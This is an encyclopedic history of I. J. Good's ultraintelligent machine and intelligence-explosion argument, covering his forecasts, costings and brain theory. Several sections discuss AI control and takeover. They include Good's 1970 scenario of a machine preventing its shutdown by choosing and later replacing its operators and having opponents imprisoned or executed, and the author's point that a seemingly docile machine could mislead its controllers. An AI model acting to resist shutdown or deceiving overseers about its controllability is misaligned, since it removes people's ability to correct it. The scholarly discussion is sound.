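# The ultraintelligent machine: from I. J. Good's forecast to popular joke

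## What the term meant and where it came from

In a 1965 paper on how people might build an ultraintelligent machine, the British statistician Irving John Good defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". He thought that such a machine would design better machines, a runaway process he called an "intelligence explosion", and that the first one would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Over the next two decades, popular science writers and film-makers spread the idea, critics attacked it, and comic writers joked about all-knowing computers. By the end of the century no such machine existed, and the forecast seemed fanciful to many people. "Superintelligence" has replaced Good's word as the usual term for intelligence far above the human level.

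### The definition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) required the machine to "far surpass" even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity, though he did not say by how much. A program that beat the world chess champion and proved theorems better than any mathematician would not qualify if a good novelist could still write better than it could.

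He also defined the machine only by what it can do, without mentioning consciousness or feelings. Good did wonder whether a machine could feel pain, but he listed that among the ethical problems such machines would raise, and a machine could meet his definition either way. The definition also leaves open how the machine is built. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network (a machine made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change with training), but he allowed that it might not. The definition gives no date either. Good made that prediction separately, in his conclusions, so someone can find the concept clear and still think the timing absurd.

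Good left "intellectual activities" loosely defined. He gave no list, although he expected the machine to translate languages and perhaps to write fine prose and poetry at high speed. His definition demands more than his argument needs, because the intelligence explosion depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. A sceptic who believed that no machine would ever write a great poem, and so that none would ever be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, would still have to consider a machine that was better than any engineer at designing machines.

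People often quote the definition together with Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention anyone need make. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* omits this condition, so the claim reads as an unconditional promise.

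### Good and his paper

Good (1916–2009) knew computers from their beginnings. He was a Londoner and a mathematical prodigy who won the Cambridgeshire chess championship in 1939 and took his Cambridge doctorate in 1941 (Banks, 1996, *A conversation with I. J. Good*). According to the Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, he worked his first shift at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, on 27 May 1941, in Hut Eight, which worked on German naval ciphers. In his curriculum vitae, Good described himself as the main statistician there under, in turn, the mathematician Alan Turing, the chess champion Hugh Alexander and the mathematician Max Newman.

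After the war he lectured on mathematics and electronic computing at Manchester University and helped design the Manchester Mark 1, one of the first computers to store its program in memory. From 1948 to 1959 he worked for Government Communications Headquarters, the British signals intelligence agency, and then for the Admiralty's research laboratory. He also consulted for IBM for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959.

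When the 1965 paper appeared, Good was a senior research fellow at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, posts that the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* dates from 1964 to 1967. The paper grew out of talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to the IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute, in January 1963. He finished the first draft that April, while working in the United States for the Institute for Defense Analyses, and changed it only slightly in May 1964. The forecast therefore rests on what computers could do two or three years before it was published.

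### What computers could do around 1960

Computers could not yet do much that looked like thinking. In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good named two achievements, playing draughts (checkers) and proving elementary theorems in mathematics. He was fond of one proof, which showed that a triangle AOB with equal sides OA and OB also has equal base angles. The usual schoolbook proof draws a line down the middle, but the program compared the triangle with itself, read in the opposite order. Triangles AOB and BOA have two pairs of equal sides and the same angle between them, so they are congruent and the base angles match. Good remarked that some of the machine proofs were better than those the programmers would have thought of.

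Other work was less advanced. In his December 1958 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) discussed the Perceptron, a device with which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to imitate learning in the brain. It seemed able to tell shapes in the left half of its field of view from shapes in the right half, and Good had heard a rumour that it could tell squares from circles. He complained that nobody had properly reported the experiments. Nobody could yet program a computer effectively in ordinary typed English, and Good thought this would have to wait for nearly perfect machine translation. Storage was the furthest along. He estimated that a machine could already hold the ten million statements a person might learn in a lifetime, but finding the right one at the right moment was still a problem.

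A common remark at computing conferences at the time was that a computer will do only what someone has programmed it to do, except when it goes wrong. Good granted that the remark had been useful for explaining computers to beginners. He recalled that early machines often went wrong, and that even then they did nothing intelligent. But he thought the remark had "begun to wear thin" once programs could produce proofs that their programmers had not foreseen. He was confident because the work was improving quickly, though he admitted in the same essay that programs had so far shown little really original thought.

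### Forerunners

The idea that machines might overtake people is much older than computers. On 13 June 1863 *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, which reproduces a news report on the letter, shows how closely he followed Darwin. Butler treated machines as species, with the watch descending from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. In his account, people make all the improvements over a very long time, and machines do not improve other machines.

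Turing gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) as a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", since machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected the machines to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler developed his letter. In another broadcast that year, Turing warned that people would feel greatly humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient by switching off the power. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) lists that broadcast alongside Good's term as a source of the modern idea. Turing described machines getting ahead through learning and conversation, but did not describe them designing their successors.

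John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, had already worked on that step. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he said that machines ordinarily make things simpler than themselves, but that this is true only below a critical size. Above it, each automaton could produce others more complex than itself and "of higher potentialities", and the process could become explosive. lukeprog (2012) quotes the lectures in a timeline of early ideas on the subject in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In 1952 the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch retold the proposal and added that such a machine, being able to learn, could build others better adapted to their surroundings. Both ideas are close to Good's explosion, but von Neumann described growing complexity and McCulloch described growing adaptation to an environment. Neither man compared the machines with human thinkers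 in these passages. Good also wrote of a "critical size" in his 1958 lecture, but he cited von Neumann there only on how to get reliable results from unreliable parts, so the shared phrase is weak evidence that he borrowed the idea.

Von Neumann is better known in this connection for a remark that he may not have made in those words. In the 1958 memoir *John von Neumann*, his old friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching an essential "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam was summarizing the conversation after von Neumann's death, and his sentence concerns technology in general and does not mention thinking machines. When he sent the first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, he said he had written it in haste (Ulam, 1957). Vernor Vinge, a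 mathematician and science fiction writer, later applied the word to the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

The most developed forerunner came from the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) answers the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. Ashby wrote that medieval engineers must have said something similar about muscle power, that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. Yet one stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running, because he uses his small power to release a much larger one. Ashby thought intelligence could be amplified in the same way, since he took it to consist of picking the right answer out of many possible ones. In his example, a man who chooses between two plumbers makes a choice of one bit, and his secretary then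 makes a choice of 15.6 bits by finding that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory. Ashby concluded that a designer can likewise build a device that does far more selecting than the designer did.

Ashby had a small working example, the Homeostat, which switched among about 300,000 random settings until its four needles came to rest in the middle. He had not foreseen in detail which settings would work. He joked that, since a workman commands about ten thousand times the power of his muscles, a brain-worker with an amplifier of the same ratio would bring to his problems "an I.Q. of a million". But people set the problem for Ashby's machine, which stops when it reaches a solution, and nothing in the mechanism leads to a second, better amplifier.

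Good supplied that link. In 1962 and again in 1965, he traced the idea of the explosion to his 1951 review of a book on calculating machines by the physicist Douglas Hartree. His 1958 IBM lecture contains the full idea that a sufficiently good machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, would set about designing a better one. The 1965 paper added the name and the definition. Good also estimated how long the process would take, which none of the other statements described here does.

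### Telling a prediction from a joke

Showing that the idea later went from prediction to joke requires criteria that apply equally to 1965 and 1995. The easiest to check is who is speaking. A prediction comes from someone who knows the field, speaks in earnest and would look foolish if it failed, whereas a joke comes from a comedian or a character in a story. Tone is a poor guide because serious people had fun with this subject from the start. The logician Robin Gandy remembered Turing reading aloud from his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle. In Good's 1962 essay, an American and a Russian machine meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, and the passage ends with the cry "Oracles of the world unite!" But in the next paragraph he gives a year and a price. Butler is hard to classify because he wrote under a false name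 and then put the argument into a satirical novel, yet also came to defend it in public.

Where a piece was published helps to sort such cases. Academic Press printed Good's 1965 paper, nearly sixty pages long, in the technical series *Advances in Computers*. Toon (2016) notes in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* that Good also put the case to general readers that year in *New Scientist*. The 1962 essay came out in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection that Good edited and filled with what he called partly baked ideas. The collection was less formal than the technical series, but much more formal than a comic novel or a television sketch.

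A dated forecast, one that names a year or a period, is a stronger sign of seriousness because it can fail, unlike Butler's "course of ages." A joke about clever machines needs no date, though a forecaster's date may itself become a joke once it has passed. The lack of a date is weaker evidence that a forecaster isn't serious, since a careful scientist may leave it out for fear of being wrong.

The ultraintelligent machine remains a serious idea as long as specialists answer the jokes about it, however funny the exchange. In August 1962 the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He also answered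 a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, pointing out that the machine could improve itself bit by bit instead. The idea has become a joke when people laugh and no specialist thinks a reply worth writing. It is harder to judge when researchers neither laugh nor answer, since they may simply be busy with something else.

Good's forecast was ignored more often than it was disputed. He found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom made the point about machines designing machines, and he warned that his remarks "might appear fanciful to some readers". He also recalled that around 1950 most scientists had denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. The idea had little standing to lose, because although a few well-placed people had argued for it in earnest, most of their colleagues had never taken it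 up.

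## Good's argument and his dated forecasts, 1959 to 1970

Good made the case for the ultraintelligent machine four times in about twelve years. IBM issued his lecture on perceptrons in June 1959, six months after he gave it. A chapter followed in 1962, the long paper in 1965, and an article on the social effects of computers in 1970. He kept the same argument but changed the forecast date, the estimated cost and the precautions he recommended.

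### The argument in steps

The argument takes up one short paragraph of the 1965 paper. Written out, it has six steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines, including machines better than itself.
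4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good wrote down everything here except step 4, which he left readers to supply. Step 3 also assumes slightly more than the definition states, because a machine that designs better than any engineer might still be unable to design something better than itself. The best support for step 3 is that the machine's human designers would already have built something cleverer than themselves, so a better designer ought to manage the same. A sceptic can reply that the next improvement may be much harder than the last one.

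Step 5 depends on how large the improvements are. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, its successor scores 150, and each later gain is half the previous one. The scores run 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, but never reach 200. If each machine instead scores 50% higher than its predecessor, the scores run 150, 225, 337.5, and pass 1,000 at the sixth redesign. Every machine in both series designs a better one, but only the steady proportional gains of the second series produce an explosion.

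Good gave no rule for the size of the gains. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, credits him with the basic argument and describes each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines, which amounts to step 4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, begins his study with Good's paragraph and treats the rate of growth from using intelligence to produce more intelligence as an open problem.

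Good wrote in 1959 that the explosion would "clearly" occur, and in 1965 that it would "unquestionably" follow, once somebody had built a machine that was good at designing machines. He used betting terms such as "odds on" for whether and when anyone would build one. In a note to the 1962 chapter, he defined explosive development in science as development far faster than any science had developed before. People could check that claim without measuring the machines' intelligence.

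Steps 1 to 5 do not depend on the condition in step 6. A machine that was not docile at all could still set off an intelligence explosion, and people would still lack the invention they most needed, a way to control it. Good expected the machine itself to provide that. James Barrat, an American film-maker who wrote about Good in his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, stressed that control "isn't a given" and that people would have to get it from the machine. They would therefore have to trust the machine's advice on how to keep it trustworthy, and a machine that only seemed docile could give them bad advice. Good did not discuss this difficulty in 1965, though he came close to it in 1970.

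### 1959: twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half

Good made his first dated forecast in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. He said that anyone deciding how much to spend on artificial brains had to guess the probability of various degrees of success. He guessed that developing "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range of 13 years and four months to 30 years. Counting from the lecture, the range runs from the spring of 1972 to the end of 1988, and counting from publication it ends in the middle of 1989.

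Good's guess applied only if somebody built such a brain within the next 100 years, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Quoting the 20 years alone therefore overstates his confidence. Suppose he put the chance of success within the century at 60 per cent, and was 80 per cent sure of the range if success came. The chance of a useful artificial brain between 1972 and 1989 would then be 48 per cent. Good gave neither figure, so it is unclear whether he thought a machine by 1989 more likely than not.

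It is also unclear how capable a machine Good meant by "really useful". Open Philanthropy (2016), an American grant-making foundation, concluded in a review of past AI forecasts that he seems to have predicted both human-level machines and an intelligence explosion within a few decades. The lecture supports that reading, because near the end Good said that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, the point at which it could improve on its own design. If so, the useful brain and the explosion would arrive close together, though he gave a date only for the useful brain.

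Good's reasons were mostly about engineering. The strongest argument against early success was the number of neurons in the human cortex, which he put at about five billion, though he noted that a chimpanzee has almost as many. But he expected electronic parts to be more reliable than neurons, to work perhaps a million times as fast within ten years, and to become very small and cheap. He also thought engineers could direct artificial selection intelligently, whereas natural evolution was blind and extremely wasteful. He granted that evolution had worked for a very long time over a wide area, and that someone might therefore argue that making life chemically would be easier than making a brain. But simulations of intelligence on ordinary computers had already had limited success, and people can study their own conscious thinking by introspection.

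The 100 million dollars in the same lecture was only Good's rough price for the first machine able to design a better one, not an estimate of the whole cost of research. He predicted that once such a machine existed, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work. He said that whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. As a precaution, he proposed giving them the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say how.

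He also worried about speed. If no machine was much use below the critical size, there would be very little time between having no good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would produce partly intelligent programs early, lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Unusually, he recommended the research for the warning it would give as well as for its results.

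### 1962: lizard, baby, Newton

The 1962 chapter appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology with some standing among computer researchers despite its jokes. Good (1962), the general editor, thanked three editorial consultants, Donald Michie, Marvin Minsky and Oliver Selfridge, all of whom worked on machine intelligence. He wrote in the preface that he meant the book to raise more questions than it answered.

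His own chapter explains more explicitly how the machine would come about. Good began with a baby, which he called a very complicated device that evolution had taken billions of years to produce, only the last million of them in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty lay in the earlier stages. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which is quite unable to play draughts. After that, a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would probably cost many times as much, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would produce one equal to the baby Newton or better. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

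The steps assume that brain size sets most of the cost of a mind. Newton's brain was about the same size as anyone else's, so a genius should cost little more than an ordinary person. Good took the same view in his 1965 reply to Bowden, where he said that doubling the cost of an ordinary mind would probably be enough to produce a genius. The first step is the weakest, because evolutionary time is a poor measure of engineering difficulty. A feature may have taken evolution a very long time because it was hard to produce, or because nothing favoured it until late. Good himself had called evolution wasteful and blind in 1959, so its timetable is an odd guide for engineers, who can plan ahead.

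He then guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". That is 20 years after the December 1958 lecture, so he seems to have kept his central estimate and dropped the range around it. He expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about eight years, mainly because programming techniques were improving. Programmers could already make changes in minutes that had once taken weeks.

Good wrote the cost as a power of ten, apparently with a margin of error in the exponent, but the digits are illegible in the scan that circulates online. He considered the figure high and attributed it to the size of the cortex, which he now put at about ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches through which a neuron receives signals). He then suggested that he might have overestimated, since electronic components would eventually run about a million times as fast as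 neurons. In any case, he thought the machine would be "cheap at the price".

Good said more about life after the machines arrived in this chapter than he had in the 1959 lecture. He expected medicine and information retrieval to advance enormously each month, perhaps leaving human scientists in a supporting role. He thought that curing disease would cause overpopulation and that efficient low-grade robots would cause unemployment, so the machines would have to offer useful political and economic advice to make up for these problems. He joked that people would take sensible advice more readily if the machines came in impressive boxes that conferred status.

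The advice would be useful only if the machines were "properly 'motivated'", and Good answered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain can't be motivated. He pointed out that a homing missile behaves as if it wants to reach its target, and that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain. The missile example is enough to answer the objection, but a missile is a poor model of a safe machine because it pursues its target regardless of anything else.

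Good also wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He thought the number of machines was a matter of definition, since they could exchange information much faster than a human committee can by talking, and several working closely together would in effect be one. A single machine would remove the risk of war between machines but would concentrate all that power in one place. Good did not explain how the United Nations would keep control of a machine more intelligent than its delegates. He relied on the machine's motivation for that, as he had in 1959.

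Good admitted that he might be wrong. Machines might stop at being "merely fantastically useful" for information retrieval and other work that needs a vast memory and only a modicum of intelligence. They would still transform scientific research and trading methods. They could also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. If machines had this ceiling, Good thought, the best hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. He suggested that the ceiling might last only until these bred geniuses set to work on it. But he again called it "odds on" that no ceiling existed.

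In a note, Good considered that intelligence might be limited because a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organize, much as a business or a country can be too large. That would explain why genius so often seems close to madness and why people are not much cleverer than they are. He preferred to explain these by the ill-treatment that geniuses and madmen had often suffered in youth, and by the possibility that a bigger head would make a person top-heavy. A machine would not have the physical limits of a skull. In another note, he passed on a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural networks could be very misleading if the networks had too few parts. A small network might fail where a large one would succeed, or its success might not carry over to a larger one.

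An editor's note at the end of the chapter adds a different objection, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress. The editor's example was psychical research, where he thought human scientists might draw clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The example is dated, but the general point applies to step 5 of the argument, because cleverer machines would not necessarily speed up discovery if the slow part of the work is something other than thinking.

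### 1965: more probable than not

In the conclusions of the 1965 paper, Good no longer gave a specific year for the ultraintelligent machine. *I. J. Good*, an entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that lists failed predictions about AI, quotes his forecast that such a machine would "more probable than not" exist within the twentieth century. The site counts this as a 35-year forecast, from 1965 to 2000, but it covers almost 38 years if counted from the first draft of April 1963.

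Good's guess of 1978 was a central estimate, with machines about as likely to come earlier as later, whereas the end of the century was a deadline. The 22 years between them therefore need not mean that he expected a delay. The deadline fits his 1959 forecast well. He had said then that success within 100 years was more likely than not, and that if it came it would probably come by 1989. On those assumptions, most of the chance of success already lay before 2000, so he may have changed very little except his wording. He also dropped the separate condition about the next 100 years, which made the forecast easier to judge.

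Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who treats a probability as a degree of belief that should change as evidence comes in. In the 1965 paper he defined reasoning as logic plus probability, and he remarked that very few statisticians had accepted this view in 1950 and that those who did were still a minority. Barrat illustrated Good's approach with his views on religion, in a part of the book that Gizmodo reprinted. Good did not believe in God, but he gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no evidence could change the mind of someone who started out completely certain. So "more probable than not" meant a personal degree of belief above one half, which could have been 51 per cent or 90 per cent.

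The paper also contains nearer-term forecasts. Good thought that until ultraintelligent machines existed, the best intellectual work might come from people and computers in very close partnership. He traced the idea to a private remark by Max Newman in 1946, that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". A chess player could already work this way, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. Good expected that by about 1980 such partnerships would have achieved enough to attract large grants, and that large computers would "surely" have reached a billion pulses a second. His account of who would pay for the ultraintelligent machine relied on these forecasts, though his explosion argument did not.

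### What the machine would be worth

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive, so he had to justify the cost. He compared its value with that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world a writer named Carter had estimated at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more than Keynes. Since it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he thought it might not be extravagant to value it at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes".

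Good supposed that an artificial neuron would cost ten dollars. A hundred billion dollars would then buy ten billion of them, which he thought might be enough to simulate every neuron in a brain and in "a whole man". In 1959 he had given the same figure for the brain alone, and about ten times as many for the whole nervous system. He did not expect anyone to provide a hundred billion dollars. He thought the most anyone would put up was about a thousandth of a Keynes, a "millikeynes", and that even this might be hard to get "without first building the machine!"

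The table converts these amounts at 2.80 dollars to the pound, the official rate when he was writing.

| Item | In pounds | In dollars | In keynes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes | 100,000 million | 280 billion | 1 |
| Ultraintelligent machine (a megakeynes) | 100,000 million million | 280,000 million million | 1,000,000 |
| Simulated brain at $10 a neuron | about 36,000 million | 100 billion | about 0.36 |
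| Likely funding (a millikeynes) | 100 million | 280 million | 0.001 |

On these figures, a complete artificial brain would cost about a third of what Keynes was worth, a bargain if it came anywhere near his ability. The money Good thought obtainable would buy only 28 million artificial neurons, roughly 0.3 per cent of a brain, so the machine would need a much cheaper design than a full simulation. This likely budget is less than three times the 100 million dollars he had mentioned in 1959.

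Good added that the spending would be justified if it gave a certain chance of success. An online transcription of the paper gives that chance as "108", with a typist's note to check the superscript. A probability cannot be 10⁸, so the transcriber probably lost a minus sign. A gamble breaks even when the chance of winning multiplied by the prize equals the stake. In Good's figures, the stake is a thousandth of a Keynes and the prize is a million Keyneses, so the break-even chance is 10⁻⁹, or one in a thousand million. If Good wrote 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million, he allowed the investor a tenfold margin.

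That calculation assumes that the machine would turn out well, though Good had just said that the sign of its value was "uncertain". If a finished machine had a 60 per cent chance of being worth a megakeynes and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its average value would be 200,000 Keyneses, and the break-even chance of success would rise to only one in 200 million. If good and bad outcomes were equally likely, the average value would be zero and no chance of success would justify spending anything. If a bad outcome were more likely, a better chance of success would make the investment worse. The case for investing therefore depends on whether the machine is more likely to help than to harm, and Good did not estimate that.

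Good listed what might go wrong. The human race might become redundant, and a machine might feel pain, especially if it contained chemical artificial neurons. He also wondered whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete. The machines would create social problems, though they might also solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men". People would fear and respect the machines and might even love them. He then warned that these remarks "might appear fanciful to some readers", but said that to him they seemed "very real and urgent".

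### 1970: a deadline for the safeguards

By 1970 Good was paying more attention to the dangers. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), published in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, sorted computers from their prehistory onwards into thirteen generations, five of them still in the future. In it Good referred to his earlier argument and expected the ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades". The abstract gives no year, but readers of the full article report that he had 1993 or 1994 in mind. Lukeprog quotes a sentence from Good on the machine's chances, but the word "soon" in it is an editor's insertion in square brackets, so it does not settle the year either. Both 1993 and 1994 would fit the abstract and the 1965 deadline.

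Good set an earlier date for discussing safeguards. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications by 1980, and he proposed that somebody start an association for the purpose. He argued that even a small chance that the machine would arrive soon was reason enough to begin, because the consequences "would be so enormous, good or bad". He had used the same reasoning in the megakeynes costing, where a tiny chance of a vast benefit justified the money. In 1970 he applied it to harm as well and concluded that people should prepare. The proposal seems to have gone nowhere at the time. The article reportedly attracted some notice for what it revealed about his secret wartime work with Turing.

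He also reconsidered switching off the power, the remedy Turing had mentioned in 1951. As lukeprog quotes him, Good thought it was "not as simple as that", and he imagined how a machine might prevent it. The machine could recommend its own operators and advise paying them well. It could choose older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" (after the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century) and eventually have them imprisoned or executed.

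The machine does most of this by giving advice that people accept. This is also a problem for Good's 1965 idea of a docile machine, because a machine that makes helpful recommendations about its own staffing looks docile. Good concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. He had returned to his 1959 position that the machines' aims mattered most.

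He then asked whether human extinction would be the worst outcome. If machines replaced people, their society might continue to be complex and interesting, but apparently to no purpose, since nobody would be there to take an interest in it. If machines cannot be conscious, the result would be a "zombie world", to which he gave a utility of zero. He thought this would be preferable to many human societies, which had scored below zero because most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. This comparison assumes that machines feel nothing, which Good had left open in 1965. If machines can suffer, their world could also score below zero. Good also didn't compare the zombie world with the happier societies that people might have built.

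Besides giving warnings, Good proposed what he called "press-button peace", based on international cooperation by computer, which continues the idea of a single machine under the United Nations. He also described many future uses of computers, some of them natural extensions of existing ones.

### From survival to extinction

Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Julius Lukasiewicz softened the claim in 1974, as lukeprog shows, writing that survival "may depend" on such a machine but that it might instead take over and make the human race redundant. Good was still hopeful in 1982. He observed that 2,500 years of philosophy had not settled the questions that designers of an ethical machine would face, and he did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to answer them.

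By 1998, according to Barrat, Good had changed his mind and suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition meant that nobody could stop the machines from taking over. In 1962, by contrast, he had expected American and Russian machines to avoid conflict by joining together, which he thought might lead to world government.

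The only evidence for this change of view is an unpublished autobiographical statement that Good wrote in the third person, and he does not seem to have published the view elsewhere. Barrat quoted the statement in a book that came out four years after Good's death, so Good could not confirm or correct the account. The account is still believable, because Good had already mentioned extermination in the 1959 lecture, left open in the 1965 paper whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, and described a takeover in some detail in the 1970 article. The statement gives no argument beyond the point about competition, and Good wrote only that he suspected extinction, without giving a probability or a date.

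## How Good thought the machine would be built

Good's 1965 paper is 58 pages long, but it covers the intelligence explosion in only a few lines near the start and a sentence or two in the conclusions. About 41 pages set out a theory of how the brain communicates, remembers and understands. When Virginia Tech reissued the paper as a technical report in 2005, its catalogue used the opening lines as the abstract. In them, Good mentions machines that design later machines, but he says more about the brain and "subassemblies" (groups of neurons).

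Good believed designers would need to understand the human brain, human thought, or both. In his 1958 lecture, he described two approaches. Designers could imitate the physiology of the brain, or they could analyse an intelligent activity such as chess and program any machine to do it. Most researchers were writing programs, but he pointed out that someone might copy the brain's structure without understanding it. In 1965 he based his design on the brain.

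### From noisy signals to meaning

Good started with communication engineering. Noise distorts a signal, but if the possible signals differ enough, the receiver can work out which one the sender meant and replace the distorted version with a clean copy. He called this "regeneration" and thought the brain did it at every level of language. A listener turns sounds into phonemes (the basic speech sounds of a language), phonemes into words, words into sentences and sentences into meanings. At each level the listener keeps the clean version and drops most of the detail, which leaves less to store.

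Dropping detail too early causes mistakes. Suppose a listener hears a word that is 60 per cent likely to be "bark" and 40 per cent likely to be "park". If the listener settles on "bark" at once, the rest of the sentence can't correct the error. If the listener keeps both possibilities and the rest of the sentence fits "park" ten times as well, "park" becomes about 87 per cent likely. Good called this "probabilistic regeneration", and he thought a machine would need it to understand ordinary speech, unless people spoke with "priggish accuracy". He considered it proven that expectations affect which words people recognise, and he mentioned a sales trick that relies on this. The seller of a speech machine tells the audience beforehand what the machine will say, so they find it easy to understand.

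Meaning is the last level, and Good thought that storing meanings also saved space. People often remember what a text meant but seldom its wording. He supposed, as a pure guess, that there were 100 ways to word any statement. A brain that stored each wording separately would need 100 × 100, or 10,000, links to connect two ideas, while a brain that stored meanings would need one. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would have to store meanings too.

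### Memory as a library search

Good compared remembering something with finding a document in a library. A reader supplies index terms, and each one changes the probability that a particular document is the right one. If the terms give independent information, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

log P(D | W₁, …, Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + … + I(D : Wₘ)

Here P(D) is the probability of document D before the reader supplies any terms, and I(D : W) is the logarithm of the factor by which term W multiplies that probability. For example, if a memory starts with a chance of one in 1,000, and one clue multiplies it by 20 and another by 10, the chance becomes 200 in 1,000, or one in five.

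Clues often overlap, so the formula needs corrections for pairs of clues, groups of three and so on. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has 450 million pairs and about 4.5 trillion groups of three, and nobody hears enough speech to learn them all by counting. People also connect words they have never encountered together. Good's example was "ferry" and "fare", which a person can link because a ferry is a vehicle like a bus. He therefore wanted the machine to group related words into "clumps", so that what it learned about one word would help with the others.

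Good was almost certain that the brain searches its memories in parallel, because neurons work too slowly to check them one by one. He also cited the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation of why a few words are very common and most are rare. That explanation works only if the effort of finding a word grows with the logarithm of its frequency rank, so that the 1,000th most common word takes three times as much effort as the tenth. Searching down a list would take 100 times as much effort for the 1,000th word as for the tenth. The slowness of neurons is the better evidence, because the word frequencies support a parallel search only if Mandelbrot's explanation is right.

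### Cell assemblies and subassemblies

Good adapted a theory by the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb to explain how a brain could do all this. Hebb proposed that a thought is the activity of a "cell assembly", a very large group of neurons that excite one another and stay active together for about half a second. An active assembly tends to suppress the others, so one thought dominates at a time. Long-term memories are stored in the strengths of the synapses, the connections between neurons.

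Good added smaller groups, called subassemblies, whose neurons are more densely connected among themselves. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly comes next. Two ideas are associated largely because their assemblies share subassemblies. Good suggested that active assemblies correspond to conscious thoughts and subassemblies to unconscious ones, which would explain why a new idea can seem to come in a flash of inspiration.

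Good used the recitation of pi to show how this might work. The mathematician A. C. Aitken could recite several hundred digits. If he had one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9, the assembly for 6 could not by itself determine the next digit, because many different digits follow a 6. But subassemblies from the previous digits would still be active, each set fading at its own rate, and together they would identify the last six digits. In pi, 415926 is followed by 5. The theory implies that a reciter who slowed down too much would lose his place. Good noted that the slowest workable speed would show how long subassemblies last, but he reported no such experiment.

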